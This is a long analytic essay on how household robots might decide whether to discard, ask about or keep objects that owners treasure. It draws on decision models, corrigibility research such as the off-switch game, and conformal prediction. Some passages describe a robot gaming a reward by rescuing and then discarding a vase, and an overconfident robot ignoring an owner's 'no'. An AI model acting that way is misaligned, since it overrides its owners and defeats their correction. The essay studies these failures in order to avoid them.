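A robot that stays for months could see things that a visitor or a single picture would miss, such as a family adding to its shell collection. Records of handling, which helped COOL so much with ownership, might also reveal a good deal about attachment. The hardware for constant watching is arriving. Koetsier (2026), in *Your Humanoid Robot Might Also Be Your Smart Home Hub*, describes a NEO head without a body that could sit on a mantelpiece and control the home.

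Storage is no obstacle. COOL needs about 11 kilobytes for each observation. If a robot made one every minute for 12 hours a day, six months of observations would take up

720 × 180 × 11 KB ≈ 1.4 GB

which would fit easily on a phone.

A robot might learn even more about what an object means to its owner by listening than by looking. People tell guests and grandchildren stories about their things, and the memory tests suggest that a model can often use a fact about an object once somebody has put it into words. A robot that overheard the story of the broken mug would need no other cue. But 1X says that NEO recognises when someone is addressing it, so that it listens and responds only when appropriate. This sensibly protects the family's conversations, but NEO could also miss a story told to somebody else.

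The main argument against relying on observation is that people rarely touch some of the things they treasure. Suppose that someone opens a box once a year on average, at random times. The chance that they open it at least once during m months of watching is

1 − e^(−m/12)

The chance is 39 per cent after six months and 63 per cent after a year. If the person opens the box only once every ten years, the chance after six months is about 5 per cent. Even if the robot sees them open it, they may be looking for something else, such as the Christmas lights.

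Privacy concerns make it harder for a robot to learn which belongings matter to its owner. Road to VR reports that owners can keep 1X's robot NEO out of parts of the home, and that it may be able to blur people in what it sees. According to the same report, 1X's chief executive describes privacy as a sliding scale, on which NEO works better the more data its owner shares. People keep many of their keepsakes in bedrooms and studies, which many would close to a camera, so an owner who wanted NEO to recognise those keepsakes would have to let it see inside these rooms.

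The robot would watch other people as well as the owner. Huber and colleagues obtained consent from everyone in their study because COOL's stored descriptions could be used to recognise people. A family can't easily get consent from every visitor, and a young child can't give meaningful consent to years of recording.

These drawbacks also help explain why the disagreement is hard to settle. Nguyen and colleagues and Han and colleagues both used artificial data, partly because collecting data in real homes would raise privacy concerns. To find out how much long observation reveals about personal value, researchers would have to record real households for months and then ask the residents what they treasure.

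Until somebody does this, it seems likely that watching will work well for things people use and poorly for things they store.

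## When should an agent act, leave an object alone or ask?

Even after watching a household for a year, an agent will be unsure about most of the objects in the cupboards. If the owner asks it to clear a cupboard, it can discard each object, leave it, ask about it, or set it aside where the owner can retrieve it. The best choice depends on how likely somebody is to treasure the object and how bad each kind of mistake would be. A simple calculation makes the choice clearer, although nobody knows the right numbers to use.

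Let p be the chance that somebody treasures the object, b the benefit of discarding it if nobody does, and L the loss if somebody does. Let c be the cost of a question, which is mostly the owner's time and patience. If the owner always answers correctly, which real owners won't, the expected values are

discard: (1 − p)b − pL

ask: (1 − p)b − c

leave: 0

Asking brings the same benefit as discarding, because the owner lets the agent throw out whatever doesn't matter. It replaces the expected loss pL with the burden c of answering a question. Asking is therefore better than discarding when p is greater than c/L, and better than leaving the object alone when p is less than 1 − c/b.

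Suppose that b = 1, L = 500 and c = 0.2. Losing a keepsake is then 500 times as bad as clearing a piece of junk is good, and the interruption from a question cancels a fifth of the benefit of clearing junk. The agent should ask whenever p is between 0.0004 and 0.8. To discard something without asking, it would have to be more than 99.96 per cent sure that nobody treasures it. Above 0.8, it should leave the object alone, because the owner is so likely to say no that the question isn't worth the interruption.

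Setting an object aside could be worth 0.7(1 − p) − 5p. The benefit is only 0.7 because the object still takes up space. The loss is 5 instead of 500 because an owner who misses the object can get it back.

| Object | p | Discard | Ask | Set aside | Leave |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empty crisp packet | 0.0001 | **0.95** | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Broken mug | 0.02 | −9.02 | **0.78** | 0.586 | 0 |
| Pebble with a handwritten note | 0.17 | −84.17 | **0.63** | −0.27 | 0 |
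| Framed café receipt | 0.9 | −449.9 | −0.10 | −4.43 | **0** |

All of these numbers, including the probabilities, are illustrative. No study has measured how much worse it is to lose a keepsake than to keep a useless mug.

### Which numbers matter most

Some of the results hold even if the numbers are wrong. At p = 0.02, asking is better than discarding as long as L is more than 10, so the figure of 500 for L could be almost 50 times too high and it would still be wrong to throw the mug away without asking.

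The choice between asking and setting aside is much more sensitive. If the penalty for asking a question, c, is 0.5 instead of 0.2, the value of asking about the mug falls to 0.48, below the 0.586 for setting it aside. Setting it aside becomes the better choice once c exceeds 0.394, about twice the original figure. An owner who is at work or asleep could easily find a question twice as annoying as usual. With c = 0.5, the agent should discard objects when p is below about 0.0006, set them aside up to about 0.043, ask about them up to 0.5 and leave them alone above that.

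How safe it is to set an object aside also depends on the storage. Suppose the only risk is that a treasured object never comes back, and that this counts as a loss of 500. At p = 0.02, setting the mug aside is then worse than leaving it on the shelf if the chance of losing it for good exceeds about 7 per cent. A labelled box in the garage could keep the chance below that if the owner knows about it. Portland's storage of homeless people's belongings probably could not, since owners reclaimed so little of what was stored.

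The probability that an object is cherished, p, is the hardest number to estimate. In the rough estimate for one Los Angeles home, cherished things made up 0.9 to 4.4 per cent of the visible objects, so 0.02 is a plausible starting point for an object the agent knows nothing about. But an agent could easily become too confident. If it sets p at 0.0001 for all broken crockery and the true figure is 0.01, it expects to gain 0.95 from each item it discards but loses 4.01 on average.

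The value of 0 for leaving things alone is an assumption too. It is wrong when clutter blocks a fire exit, a landlord has set a deadline, or a cassette is slowly decaying in the loft.

### What an agent gains by waiting

An agent that leaves the mug alone today can still discard it next month, but it can't undo discarding it. Arrow and Fisher (1974), in *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility*, analysed the same asymmetry in decisions about wilderness. Developed land can't be restored, but if the land stays wild, people may learn more about its worth and can still develop it later. Preserving the land therefore has an extra value, which a decision-maker overlooks by ignoring the chance to learn.

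Economists call this extra value quasi-option value. The OECD defines it as the value of the information gained by delaying an irreversible commitment. It exists only if the action is irreversible and the decision-maker is uncertain but might learn more.

Suppose an agent leaves the mug for six months and has a 30 per cent chance of finding out in that time whether anyone treasures it. Discarding it then would bring a benefit of only 0.9, because the cupboard has been full in the meantime. If the agent learns nothing, it goes on leaving the mug alone. At p = 0.02, waiting is worth

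0.3 × 0.98 × 0.9 ≈ 0.26

This is more than the 0 for leaving the mug alone for ever, but much less than the 0.78 for asking. If the mug were in a box its owner opened about once every ten years, the chance would be closer to 5 per cent than 30, and waiting would be worth only about 0.04.

Hanemann (1989), in *Information and the concept of option value*, found that quasi-option value can never exceed the value of information in the whole decision. A free and reliable answer about the mug would be worth 0.98, so waiting could not be worth more than that. Hanemann also found that some conclusions change when people can develop part of the land instead of all or none of it. An agent can also take a partial step by setting an object aside, which clears the shelf but leaves the choice open.

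### Penalties that protect everything

Estimating p for every object is difficult, so some computer scientists have tried to make agents cautious about change in general. Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, subtract a penalty from the agent's reward:

r − β × d

Here r is the reward for the task, d is how far the world has moved from some baseline, and β is the weight of the penalty. In their two examples, an agent can cross a room without breaking the vase in its way, but it can't make an omelette without breaking eggs. With a suitable β, the penalty outweighs the time saved by walking through the vase but not the reward for the omelette.

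In relative reachability, d is the average drop in how easily the agent can reach each possible state. A simpler penalty that depends only on whether the agent can return to the baseline is the same for one broken vase as for a hundred.

If the baseline is the world as the agent first found it, the agent has a reason to stop other people from changing things. In a simulated sushi restaurant, an agent with this baseline took a dish off the conveyor belt before a customer could eat it. A household robot might similarly take Alice's old coats out of the bin after she had finally decided to part with them.

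A different problem appears if the baseline is what would have happened without the agent. *Conservative Agency* (Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli, 2019) describes a robot rewarded for rescuing things people have thrown away by mistake. It could rescue a vase, collect the reward and then dispose of the vase, because the vase would have been gone if the robot had done nothing. Both teams avoid this by comparing each action with doing nothing at that moment.

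Turner and colleagues' own method, attainable utility preservation, penalises changes in what the agent could go on to achieve. The designer gives the agent a set of extra goals, and the penalty for taking action a in state s is

Σᵢ |Qᵢ(s, a) − Qᵢ(s, ∅)|

where Qᵢ is how well the agent could pursue goal i afterwards and ∅ means doing nothing. The extra goals can be random. Breaking a vase interferes with every goal that involves vases, so an agent that keeps its options open for many arbitrary goals will often keep them open for the correct goal too. In small simulated worlds, five random goals were enough. But the weight of the penalty had to be right. When it was greater than 1, the agent never finished its task, because finishing cost more than it earned.

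The decision model shows why a general penalty works poorly for household objects. If the average object has p = 0.02 and L = 500, the average expected loss from discarding one is 10. An agent given a penalty of 10 for every discarded object would never throw out anything if the benefit of doing so was 1, even an empty can. With a penalty below 1, it would throw out both the can and the broken mug. Relative reachability would vary the penalty with the physical consequences, but these are the same for the mug from London and an identical one from a supermarket.

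Such penalties also discourage irreversible effects that people want. That is why they failed the harder battery test by Shah and colleagues, although they protected the distant vase.

Newer work changes how strong the penalty is or what it is weighed against. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) adjusts the penalty's weight while the agent is working. It limits the long-run rate of bad outcomes using conformal methods, which are statistical techniques that can guarantee a limit on how often errors occur. For this to work, a household agent would presumably have to find out about its errors, but an owner might not notice that a mug is gone for years.

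*Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) scores deference to people, access to the off switch, truthfulness and low impact separately, and ranks them all above the task. No amount of tidying could then make up for overriding the owner, so the designer would not have to choose a value for L. But if the burden of a question counted only as part of the task, such an agent might ask about every crisp packet.

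### Asking what it may change

*Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality* (Zhang, Durfee and Singh, 2018) describes an agent that divides the features of its surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change and those it doesn't know about. It asks the user a small number of questions and leaves the unknown features alone until the user gives permission to change them. Its safety therefore doesn't depend on any estimate of p.

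In one example, a robot has to reach a switch as quickly as it safely can. The fastest route would dirty a carpet, and others would require moving boxes or opening a door. The robot first works out which of these objects could affect its plans. If no sensible route involves a particular box, it has no reason to ask about it.

If the robot can ask only one question, about a limited number of features, it chooses the question with the smallest maximum regret. Regret is how much better the robot could have done by asking something else. Suppose an agent clearing a spare room may ask about one thing. Removing a stack of magazines would be worth 6, a broken chair 5 and a mug 1.

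| Question | Worst case | Regret |
|---|---|---|
| Magazines | They must stay, but the chair could have gone | 5 |
| Chair | It must stay, but the magazines could have gone | 6 |
| Mug | It must stay, but the magazines could have gone | 6 |

The agent should ask about the magazines. It leaves the mug on the shelf without ever finding out whether the mug has personal value, so the owner loses only a little space.

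Zhang and colleagues tested the method in 1,500 simulated trials, in which a robot crossed a room with ten randomly placed carpets. The method always found a question with the smallest maximum regret, and it was much faster than checking every possible question. Its advantage over simpler methods was greatest when many carpets were relevant and the robot could ask about only a few. When the user was very unlikely to give permission, asking rarely helped, whichever carpets the robot asked about. In the decision model, too, asking stops being worthwhile when p is above 1 − c/b.

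This method improves on a safe plan that the robot already has. A follow-up, *Querying to Find a Safe Policy Under Uncertain Safety Constraints*, deals with robots that don't have one. It aims to minimise the expected number of questions a robot must ask before it either finds a safe plan or proves that none exists. An agent that has to make room for a cot could use this method to establish that it can't do so without moving something the owner wants left alone.

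### When the owner should decide

Deferring means leaving a decision to the person concerned, by asking or by not acting. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *The Off-Switch Game*, worked out when a robot designed to benefit a person has a reason to defer. The robot can act immediately, switch itself off, or propose an action and wait while the person decides whether to stop it. The action is worth U to the person, who knows this value, while the robot has only a probability for each possible value. If the person is rational, they stop the robot whenever U is negative. The advantage of waiting over the robot's next best option is

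Δ = min{E[U | U > 0] × P(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] × P(U < 0)}

The first quantity is the expected benefit the robot would give up by never acting, and the second is the expected harm it would do by always acting. For an object that somebody may treasure, this becomes

Δ = min{(1 − p)b, pL}

For the mug, the value of the owner's decision, Δ, is the smaller of 0.98 and 10, which is 0.98. The original game assumes that getting this decision takes nothing away from the outcome's value. If it reduces that value by c, the agent should ask whenever c is less than Δ, which gives both thresholds in the decision model.

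A robot that is already certain gains nothing by deferring, because it learns nothing from the person's decision. This is harmless if the robot is right, but *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) points out that the first version of a system may contain errors, in which case uncertainty may fail to make it accept correction. A robot that was certain broken crockery is worthless could treat the owner's "no" as a slip of the tongue. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) models the instruction to shut down as a separate part of the person's message, so the robot does not have to infer it from their preferences.

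Deferring is also worth less if the person is likely to decide badly. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues argue that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not let the toddler switch it off. They also warn that a robot made more uncertain than the evidence justifies would be safe but of little use.

A robot that asked permission before picking up each mug or touching a cushion would probably never do anything its owner disliked, but it would be so annoying as to be practically useless. *CIRL corrigibility is fragile* (Freedman and Gleave, 2022) shows that when questions burden the owner, the best robot sometimes acts without asking, even when it is slightly unsure.

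Sometimes the agent knows something the owner doesn't. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with an assistant that has a program for deleting files. There are two versions of the operating system. Only the user knows which version the computer runs, and only the assistant knows which version the program works with. All four combinations are equally likely.

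| | Program for the old version | Program for the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Old operating system | +3 | −5 |
| New operating system | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user does best to say yes only on the new system, and the average result is (−1 + 5)/4 = 1. If the assistant runs the old program without asking and asks only about the new one, the average rises to (3 − 1 + 5)/4 = 1.75. The user's answer is less useful when the assistant always asks, because the user can't take account of which program the assistant has.

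An owner usually knows far more than an agent about what a mug means to them. But a software assistant may know that a folder contains the only copy of a video, while the owner believes there is a backup. Garber and colleagues prove that if one side can tell the other everything it has observed, the other side can safely make the whole decision. The assistant should therefore mention that there is no other copy when it asks whether to delete the folder. Telling the owner only part of what it knows is less reliable. They also found that limited communication can make it optimal for an assistant to defer less often.

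### Learning while the owner is there

The off-switch game is a simple assistance game. In these games, a person and a machine share a reward function that only the person knows, and the machine has to learn it while they work together. Earlier research mostly used tiny worlds with a handful of possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft, with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. Working with a simulated builder, the assistant built 27 per cent of the house and reduced the builder's actions from 200 to 158. Real players also needed fewer actions with its help, and rated it nearly as helpful as an expert human.

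The assistant learned from corrections. When it built the walls too high and the player broke one block, it worked out the right height and removed the other extra blocks. Such mistakes do little harm, because a wrong block loses one point and anyone can remove it. An owner can't correct an agent that way after it has thrown out a keepsake. Blocks of the same type are also interchangeable, so none is irreplaceable like the mug from London.

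A person may be unable to correct a robot even when they act in time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, describe a robot and a person who are building one of two shapes from blocks. At one point, someone who wants shape A has to put the next block at the side, while someone who wants shape B can put it at the side or on top. Suppose the person wants A and puts the block at the side. If the robot had given A a probability of q, and sees the move only as a step towards finishing a shape, its new probability is at most

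2q/(1 + q)

With q = 0.2, this is only 0.33, so the robot still expects B and builds the wrong shape. If q is below one third, no move by the person can prevent this.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac propose that the robot treat the move as a deliberate signal. Somebody who wanted B could have made that clear by putting the block on top, so a block at the side means A. In a home, Alice might move a mug to the back of a cupboard that a robot is clearing. A robot that sees this only as tidying could still discard the mug, while one that treats it as a signal could infer that she wants to keep it. The approach works only if Alice is there and thinks of the mug in time.

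*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies a person and an assistant who play many rounds, in which the person's preferences may change each time. Its efficient learning methods eventually earn at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63 per cent, of the reward that the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held assumption about computation is false. The guarantee covers the total reward over many rounds, so the loss of one irreplaceable object might hardly affect the total. The assistant also has to see the reward after every round, whereas an owner may discover much later that something has gone.

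### How much control people want

People may want a say even when a robot would have made the right choice. Yang, Patel and colleagues (2025), in *Preserving Sense of Agency*, asked 21 people to imagine using four kinds of household robot. One acted autonomously, one learned from its user's demonstrations, one had a remote professional operator, and one was under the user's own remote control. Participants rated how much in control they would feel with each, on a scale from 1 to 5. The researchers' statistical model gives these ratings:

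| Robot | Predicted sense of control |
|---|---|
| User operates it | 3.4 |
| User teaches it, then it acts autonomously | 2.5 |
| Manufacturer programs it, and it acts autonomously | 1.5 |
| Remote professional operates it | 1.4, or 2.6 if the user trusts the operator |

Involving a third party reduced people's sense of control more than the robot's autonomy did. This matters for robots such as NEO, whose remote operators are strangers to the household.

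Participants wanted more control when a task was riskier. For watering plants and fetching the mail, they preferred one of the two autonomous robots. For preparing a snack for a child with allergies or fetching medication, most wanted to operate the robot themselves, and the fully autonomous robot came last. They also wanted to be more involved when a robot was helping than when a person was. Attachment could matter even for low-risk tasks. One participant would not trust a remote operator to water the plants unless the operator was also "a plant person".

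The 21 participants were all aged 18 to 34, 18 of them were women, and they judged descriptions, not robots they had used. None of the tasks involved throwing anything away. An owner might think clearing a cupboard is as harmless as fetching the mail until they remember what is in it, so an agent should not assume that permission to clear it covers every object inside.

The decision model can include this wish for control. Suppose that discarding something without permission costs the owner an extra amount a, even if they didn't want the object. Asking then beats discarding when

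p > (c − a)/L

If a is greater than c, asking is better than discarding, however small p is. For an empty crisp packet, a is probably close to zero. For the drawer beside someone's bed, a could easily be greater than c, even if the agent knew the drawer contained only old receipts.

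## How can an agent ask without asking about everything?

The first home the Los Angeles researchers counted had 2,260 visible objects in three rooms. If a robot asked about each one and the owner took ten seconds per answer, the questions would take more than six hours, without covering anything inside drawers. An agent therefore has to choose its questions. Roboticists have methods for choosing questions about who owns an object or which object somebody means, and some of these methods offer statistical guarantees. The guarantees are harder to use for personal value because treasured objects are rare.

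### Asking when the owner is in doubt

*Whose Is This?* (Hashimoto, Taniguchi and colleagues, 2026) describes COIN, a system that works out who owns the things in a home and asks the residents when it is unsure. For each object, a language model receives the object's type and position, nearby and similar-looking objects, a summary of who has used the object, and each resident's role and occupation. The model gives each resident a separate score from 0 to 1, and the scores need not add up to 1 because people can share things.

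A score of 0.7 from a language model does not mean a 70 per cent probability. COIN uses conformal prediction, a statistical method that turns such scores into a set of plausible answers. It needs calibration examples, which here are objects whose owners the researchers already know. For each of N examples, the method records how far the true owner's score fell short of 1, then sorts these shortfalls from smallest to largest. If α is the error rate the designer will accept, the threshold q is the shortfall at position

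⌈(N + 1)(1 − α)⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. The plausible owners of a new object are all the residents who score at least 1 − q. COIN uses α = 0.2, so the true owner should be in the set at least 80 per cent of the time, provided that new objects are like the calibration examples.

Suppose there are 19 examples and the shortfall at position 16 is 0.35. Then anyone who scores at least 0.65 is a plausible owner. If a cup gets 0.9 for Tom, 0.7 for his mother Mary and 0.1 for his father Bob, both Tom and Mary are plausible owners. If a laptop gets 0.95 for Bob and almost nothing for the others, Bob is the only plausible owner.

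COIN then measures its uncertainty about each object as 1 minus the average score in the set. This gives 0.2 for the cup and 0.05 for the laptop. It asks about the most uncertain object, uses the answer to revise its other estimates, and repeats this until it is certain enough about every object. It can therefore ask about an object with only one plausible owner if that person's score is too low.

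Hashimoto and colleagues tested COIN in a simulated home with three residents, 34 objects and a week of recorded activity. It identified exactly the right owner or owners for 98.8 per cent of the objects (a subset accuracy of 0.988). Without questions, it did so for only 57.4 per cent, so the high accuracy depends heavily on the residents' answers. COIN asked 28.4 questions on average, only about a sixth fewer than one per object. It probably asked this many because the researchers set a strict standard for stopping, which only the most certain 5 per cent of the calibration examples would have met.

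The guarantee is also weaker than the paper states. The paper says that the set will contain all the true owners at least 80 per cent of the time, but the method guarantees only that it will contain at least one of them that often, because the shortfall uses only the highest-scoring true owner. If Bob and Mary share a mug and score 0.95 and 0.3, the shortfall is just 0.05, although Mary would not be in the set. Using the lowest-scoring true owner instead would correct this, but it would make the sets larger and probably lead to more questions. It would be worth doing before a disposal, because an agent that overlooks a joint owner will not ask that person.

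### Choosing the most informative question

Another approach is to choose the question with the largest expected information gain, which is how much the answer should reduce the agent's uncertainty. If H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, the gain from a question is

H(before) − expected H(after)

A question with two equally likely answers gives 1 bit, and a question whose answer the agent already knows gives none.

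Hashimoto and colleagues compared COIN with ActOwL, an earlier ownership system that chooses questions this way. ActOwL asked only 19.7 questions on average but got just 67.4 per cent of the objects right. The comparison does not show that conformal prediction chooses better questions, because ActOwL had no information about the residents' backgrounds or how they had used the objects. A fair test would give both systems the same information and the same number of questions.

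Information gain works well when somebody already has an object in mind. In *Adaptive Question Generation for Ambiguous Robot Instructions Based on Information Gain*, Terashima, Yano and Tamukoh (2026) use it to choose the visible attribute, such as colour or shape, that best separates the possible objects. They then turn that attribute into a short question that is easy to answer. If two of the four cups on a table are red, asking about colour halves the possibilities.

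But information gain ignores what a mistake would cost. If a broken mug has a 2 per cent chance of being treasured, a reliable answer gives only

−0.02 log₂ 0.02 − 0.98 log₂ 0.98 ≈ 0.14 bits

Asking which of two people owns a cup could give a full bit of information. If the agent only wants to put the cup at the right place on the table, and the penalty for a mistake is 0.1, knowing the owner is worth 0.05, because the agent would otherwise be wrong half the time. In the decision model, an answer about the mug, with no penalty for asking, was worth 0.98 more than leaving the mug alone. An agent that maximised information would ask about the cup, even though the question about the mug is nearly 20 times as valuable.

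The method in *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) chooses questions by how much the answer should improve the final decision, minus the burden on the user. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternatives in 18 of 20 conditions across all the tests, one of which mixed guessing animals, worth 1 point, with diagnosing illnesses, worth 10. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) points out that, under this approach, a question has no information value if the answer would not change the agent's beliefs, its permissions or the value of its options. For example, an agent that will leave a box alone whatever the owner says has no reason to ask about it.

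*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) applied the same principle to simulated cooking tasks in which users had hidden preferences, such as for non-dairy milk. With examples from other users, the assistant satisfied 56 to 59 per cent of the preferences. A model trained to ask clarifying questions satisfied 44 per cent and asked about five times as many questions. In a separate test with ambiguous questions, versions of the assistant that aimed only to reduce uncertainty were about as accurate but needed to ask up to 2.8 times as many questions.

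Their assistant also asked less when users could correct it afterwards. That makes sense when the mistake is a wrong answer or the wrong milk, but not when the agent throws something away. More reasoning did not make ordinary models better at asking. They generally asked for fewer clarifications, apparently because they spent the extra effort on improving their answer.

### Right 98 per cent of the time

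It may seem that an agent could use COIN's method with different labels, replacing the possible owners with "treasured" and "ordinary" and asking whenever both remain plausible. But suppose that 2 per cent of the objects in a home are treasured, and an agent always answers "ordinary". The share of objects it gets right is

0.98 × 100% + 0.02 × 0% = 98%

Suppose a home has 1,000 objects, 20 of them treasured. An agent that treats every object as ordinary makes 20 mistakes, while a 95 per cent guarantee allows 50. The agent therefore meets the guarantee even though it misses every treasured object and never asks a question.

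This happens because the usual conformal guarantee is an average over all objects, so common kinds count for more than rare ones. The problem affects ownership less, since most residents own plenty of things. *Conformal prediction with macro-coverage guarantees* (Bhattacharyya, Ding and Barber, 2026) reports that in plant identification, where many species are rare, standard methods tend to include common species in their candidate lists more often than they need to and rare ones less often than they should. *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification* (Ding, Fermanian and Salmon, 2025) describes the resulting choice between short lists that often omit rare species and extremely long lists that include them. For a household agent, choosing the long lists would mean asking about nearly everything.

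### A separate promise for treasured objects

The most direct remedy is a guarantee for treasured objects alone. The agent would calibrate its threshold only on objects that people have said they treasure, and promise to recognise at least 95 per cent of such objects as possible keepsakes. For position ⌈(N + 1) × 0.95⌉ to exist in a list of N examples, N has to be at least 19. With fewer, the method has to treat every object as a possible keepsake. If researchers labelled objects at random and 2 per cent were treasured, they would need about

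19 ÷ 0.02 = 950

labelled objects to find 19.

Even then, the agent might still ask too many questions. With exactly 19 examples, the threshold is the largest shortfall, so it depends entirely on the treasured object that looks least like a keepsake. If that object is a grandmother's teapot in daily use, the agent will have to ask about almost everything in the kitchen. The guarantee would be valid, but it wouldn't help the agent tell that teapot from any other.

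*Predicted Class Correction* (Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima, 2026) estimates a threshold for a rare class without calibration examples, using the way an image classifier represents that class internally. Among such classes, this raised the coverage of the class with the lowest coverage by about 6 percentage points. But the method learns from other classes that do have examples, and with nine descriptors it needs at least 11 such classes. An agent that sorts objects into just treasured and ordinary has only one other class to learn from.

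Bhattacharyya and colleagues propose a compromise called macro-coverage, which averages the success rates of the classes regardless of how common each class is. An agent that always answered "ordinary" would score (100% + 0%) ÷ 2 = 50 per cent and fail. To reach 95 per cent, an agent would have to include the right label for at least 90 per cent of treasured objects, even if it got every ordinary one right.

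Macro-coverage needs labelled examples too. The guaranteed coverage can fall short of its target by as much as the largest value of w/N across the classes, where w is a class's weight and N is its number of labelled examples. With equal weights and five treasured examples, the shortfall could be 0.5 ÷ 5 = 10 percentage points, which is more than the 5 per cent error allowance. The method would then have to return both labels for every object to guarantee the target coverage. Avoiding this takes at least 10 treasured examples, or 18 if the designer raises the weight of treasured objects to 0.9.

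### Weighting mistakes by their cost

A guarantee can also limit expected loss instead of the number of mistakes. *Conformal Risk Training* (2025) gives the example of tumour screening, in which doctors need a limit on missed tumours as well as good overall accuracy. The basic method, conformal risk control, adjusts how cautious the agent is. As *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) explains, it chooses the least cautious setting for which

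total loss on the N examples + B ≤ (N + 1) × α

where B is the largest possible loss on one object and α is now the average loss that the designer will accept.

Suppose that throwing out a keepsake carries a loss of 500, as in the decision model, and the designer accepts an average loss of 0.5, or one lost keepsake for every 1,000 objects the agent handles. Even if the agent made no mistakes on the labelled examples, it would need at least 999 of them, because N + 1 must be at least 500 ÷ 0.5 = 1,000. With fewer examples, the agent could meet the target only by using its most cautious setting and leaving everything alone.

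The standard method assumes that more caution never increases the loss, but an agent can increase it by leaving a pile of newspapers in front of a fire exit out of caution. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) extends the guarantee to such cases, but the average loss may exceed the target by an amount that shrinks only as the number of examples grows.

Nobody has a large collection of household objects labelled by whether their owners treasure them. To provide one, a single family would have to answer the hundreds of questions the agent was meant to avoid. Researchers could combine answers from many homes, and the guarantee would hold on average for new homes like those in the study, but it could still fail badly in a home whose owner treasures unusual things. For now, an agent's report that it is 95 per cent confident a mug is ordinary gives the owner little reason to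 let it throw the mug away.

### Asking people while they tidy

An agent also needs to ask its question when somebody is willing and able to answer. Hu and colleagues tested this with EgoAsk, which uses smart glasses to show a robot what the wearer sees. The system looks for missing facts that would change how the robot helps. For each one, it generates two possible answers and checks whether they would lead to different actions. It then scores each missing fact from 0 to 2 on both its relevance to what the wearer is doing and its usefulness, multiplies the two scores, and asks about the fact with the highest result. If every result is zero, it doesn't ask anything.

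Eighteen people aged 19 to 33 tidied three sets of five objects in a laboratory arranged as a home. In one round, they decided what to teach the robot. In the other two, the robot asked questions, either after they had finished tidying or while they were still doing it. The table gives the average burden rating for each method, from 1 to 7 with higher meaning more burdensome, and the number of people who ranked it first.

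| | User decides what to teach | Robot asks afterwards | Robot asks during tidying |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spotting what the robot lacked | 4.67 | 2.87 | 2.72 |
| Recalling how they had handled the object | 3.94 | 5.33 | 3.56 |
| Interruption | 2.52 | 2.28 | 3.20 |
| Overall workload | 3.13 | 3.01 | 3.09 |
| Ranked first | 2 | 5 | 11 |

The robot's questions clearly made it easier for people to work out what it still needed to know. One participant said they would not have thought to mention how they used a laptop or where they kept it. Asking during the task also spared people some of the effort of remembering. Overall workload did not differ significantly between the methods, and there was only weak evidence that questions during the task were more disruptive.

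Hu and colleagues did not measure whether the robot learned the right things, so the study shows which method people preferred but not which one works best. The researchers also supplied the objects and asked participants to imagine owning them, so the objects had no real sentimental value to the participants. Although the paper lists emotional value among the things a robot should know, none of its sample questions for the 15 objects is about it. Most are about ownership, use, sharing and storage. The system looks for facts that affect its list of household tasks, so it would probably ask about sentimental value only if a task on the list could destroy that value.

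The preference for questions during the task may still apply to clearing out a cupboard. The owner might be holding a stored object for the first time in years, which is a good moment to ask about it. However, some participants preferred to finish the task first and then answer in comfort. One had moved on to other objects while the robot was still asking about the first.

### Rules first, then batches, then single objects

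The evidence suggests an order for an agent's questions, although nobody has tested the whole sequence. The agent can first ask for standing rules about places and categories, because one answer may cover a hundred objects. An owner might say that the study is off limits, that every photograph should be kept, and that expired food can be thrown away.

Protective rules can be broad, since a mistake costs only some space. Permission to throw things away should be narrow. Suppose the owner says that broken crockery can go, and the agent finds 20 broken pieces, each with an independent 2 per cent chance of being treasured. The chance that at least one of them is treasured is

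1 − 0.98²⁰ ≈ 33%

The agent should therefore take this rule as permission to collect the pieces, and check again before the bin lorry comes.

At that point it can ask about all 20 together, by laying them out or showing pictures of them, and asking whether anyone would miss any of them. About two times in three, the answer will be no, and one question will have settled the whole batch. Even if the agent had to follow every yes by asking about each piece separately, it would need on average only

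1 + 0.33 × 20 ≈ 7.6

questions instead of 20. In practice, the owner would probably just point to the mug. The batches should be small enough for people to look at properly.

The agent can then reserve questions about single objects for cases that rules and batches handle badly, such as a pebble with a handwritten note, something the owner hesitated over, or something that may matter to a person who hasn't seen the pictures. EgoAsk's instructions for wording questions would be useful here, as they require the system to ask about one thing at a time and not to presuppose unconfirmed facts. For example, the agent could ask "Would anyone miss this mug?" instead of "Shall I throw out this rubbish?", which presupposes that the object is rubbish.

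Some systems limit the number of questions directly. *PACT* (2026) gives a robot assistant a daily budget and tells it how much it has used. Such a limit is safe for clearing a home only if the agent leaves the remaining objects alone when the budget runs out. The agent also should not treat an unanswered message about a box as permission to empty it. When someone skips a question, for example, EgoAsk records the answer as unknown and may return to it later.

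The best order of questions may also depend on the job. *Task Matters* (2025) found that people used different questioning strategies for organising a refrigerator and for mixing cocktails. Clearing a dead parent's flat probably calls for a different approach from either.

### When the answer is wrong or out of date

The decision model assumed that owners always answer correctly. If they wrongly approve the disposal of a treasured object with probability e, the value of asking about the broken mug falls from 0.78 to

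0.78 − 0.02 × e × 500 = 0.78 − 10e

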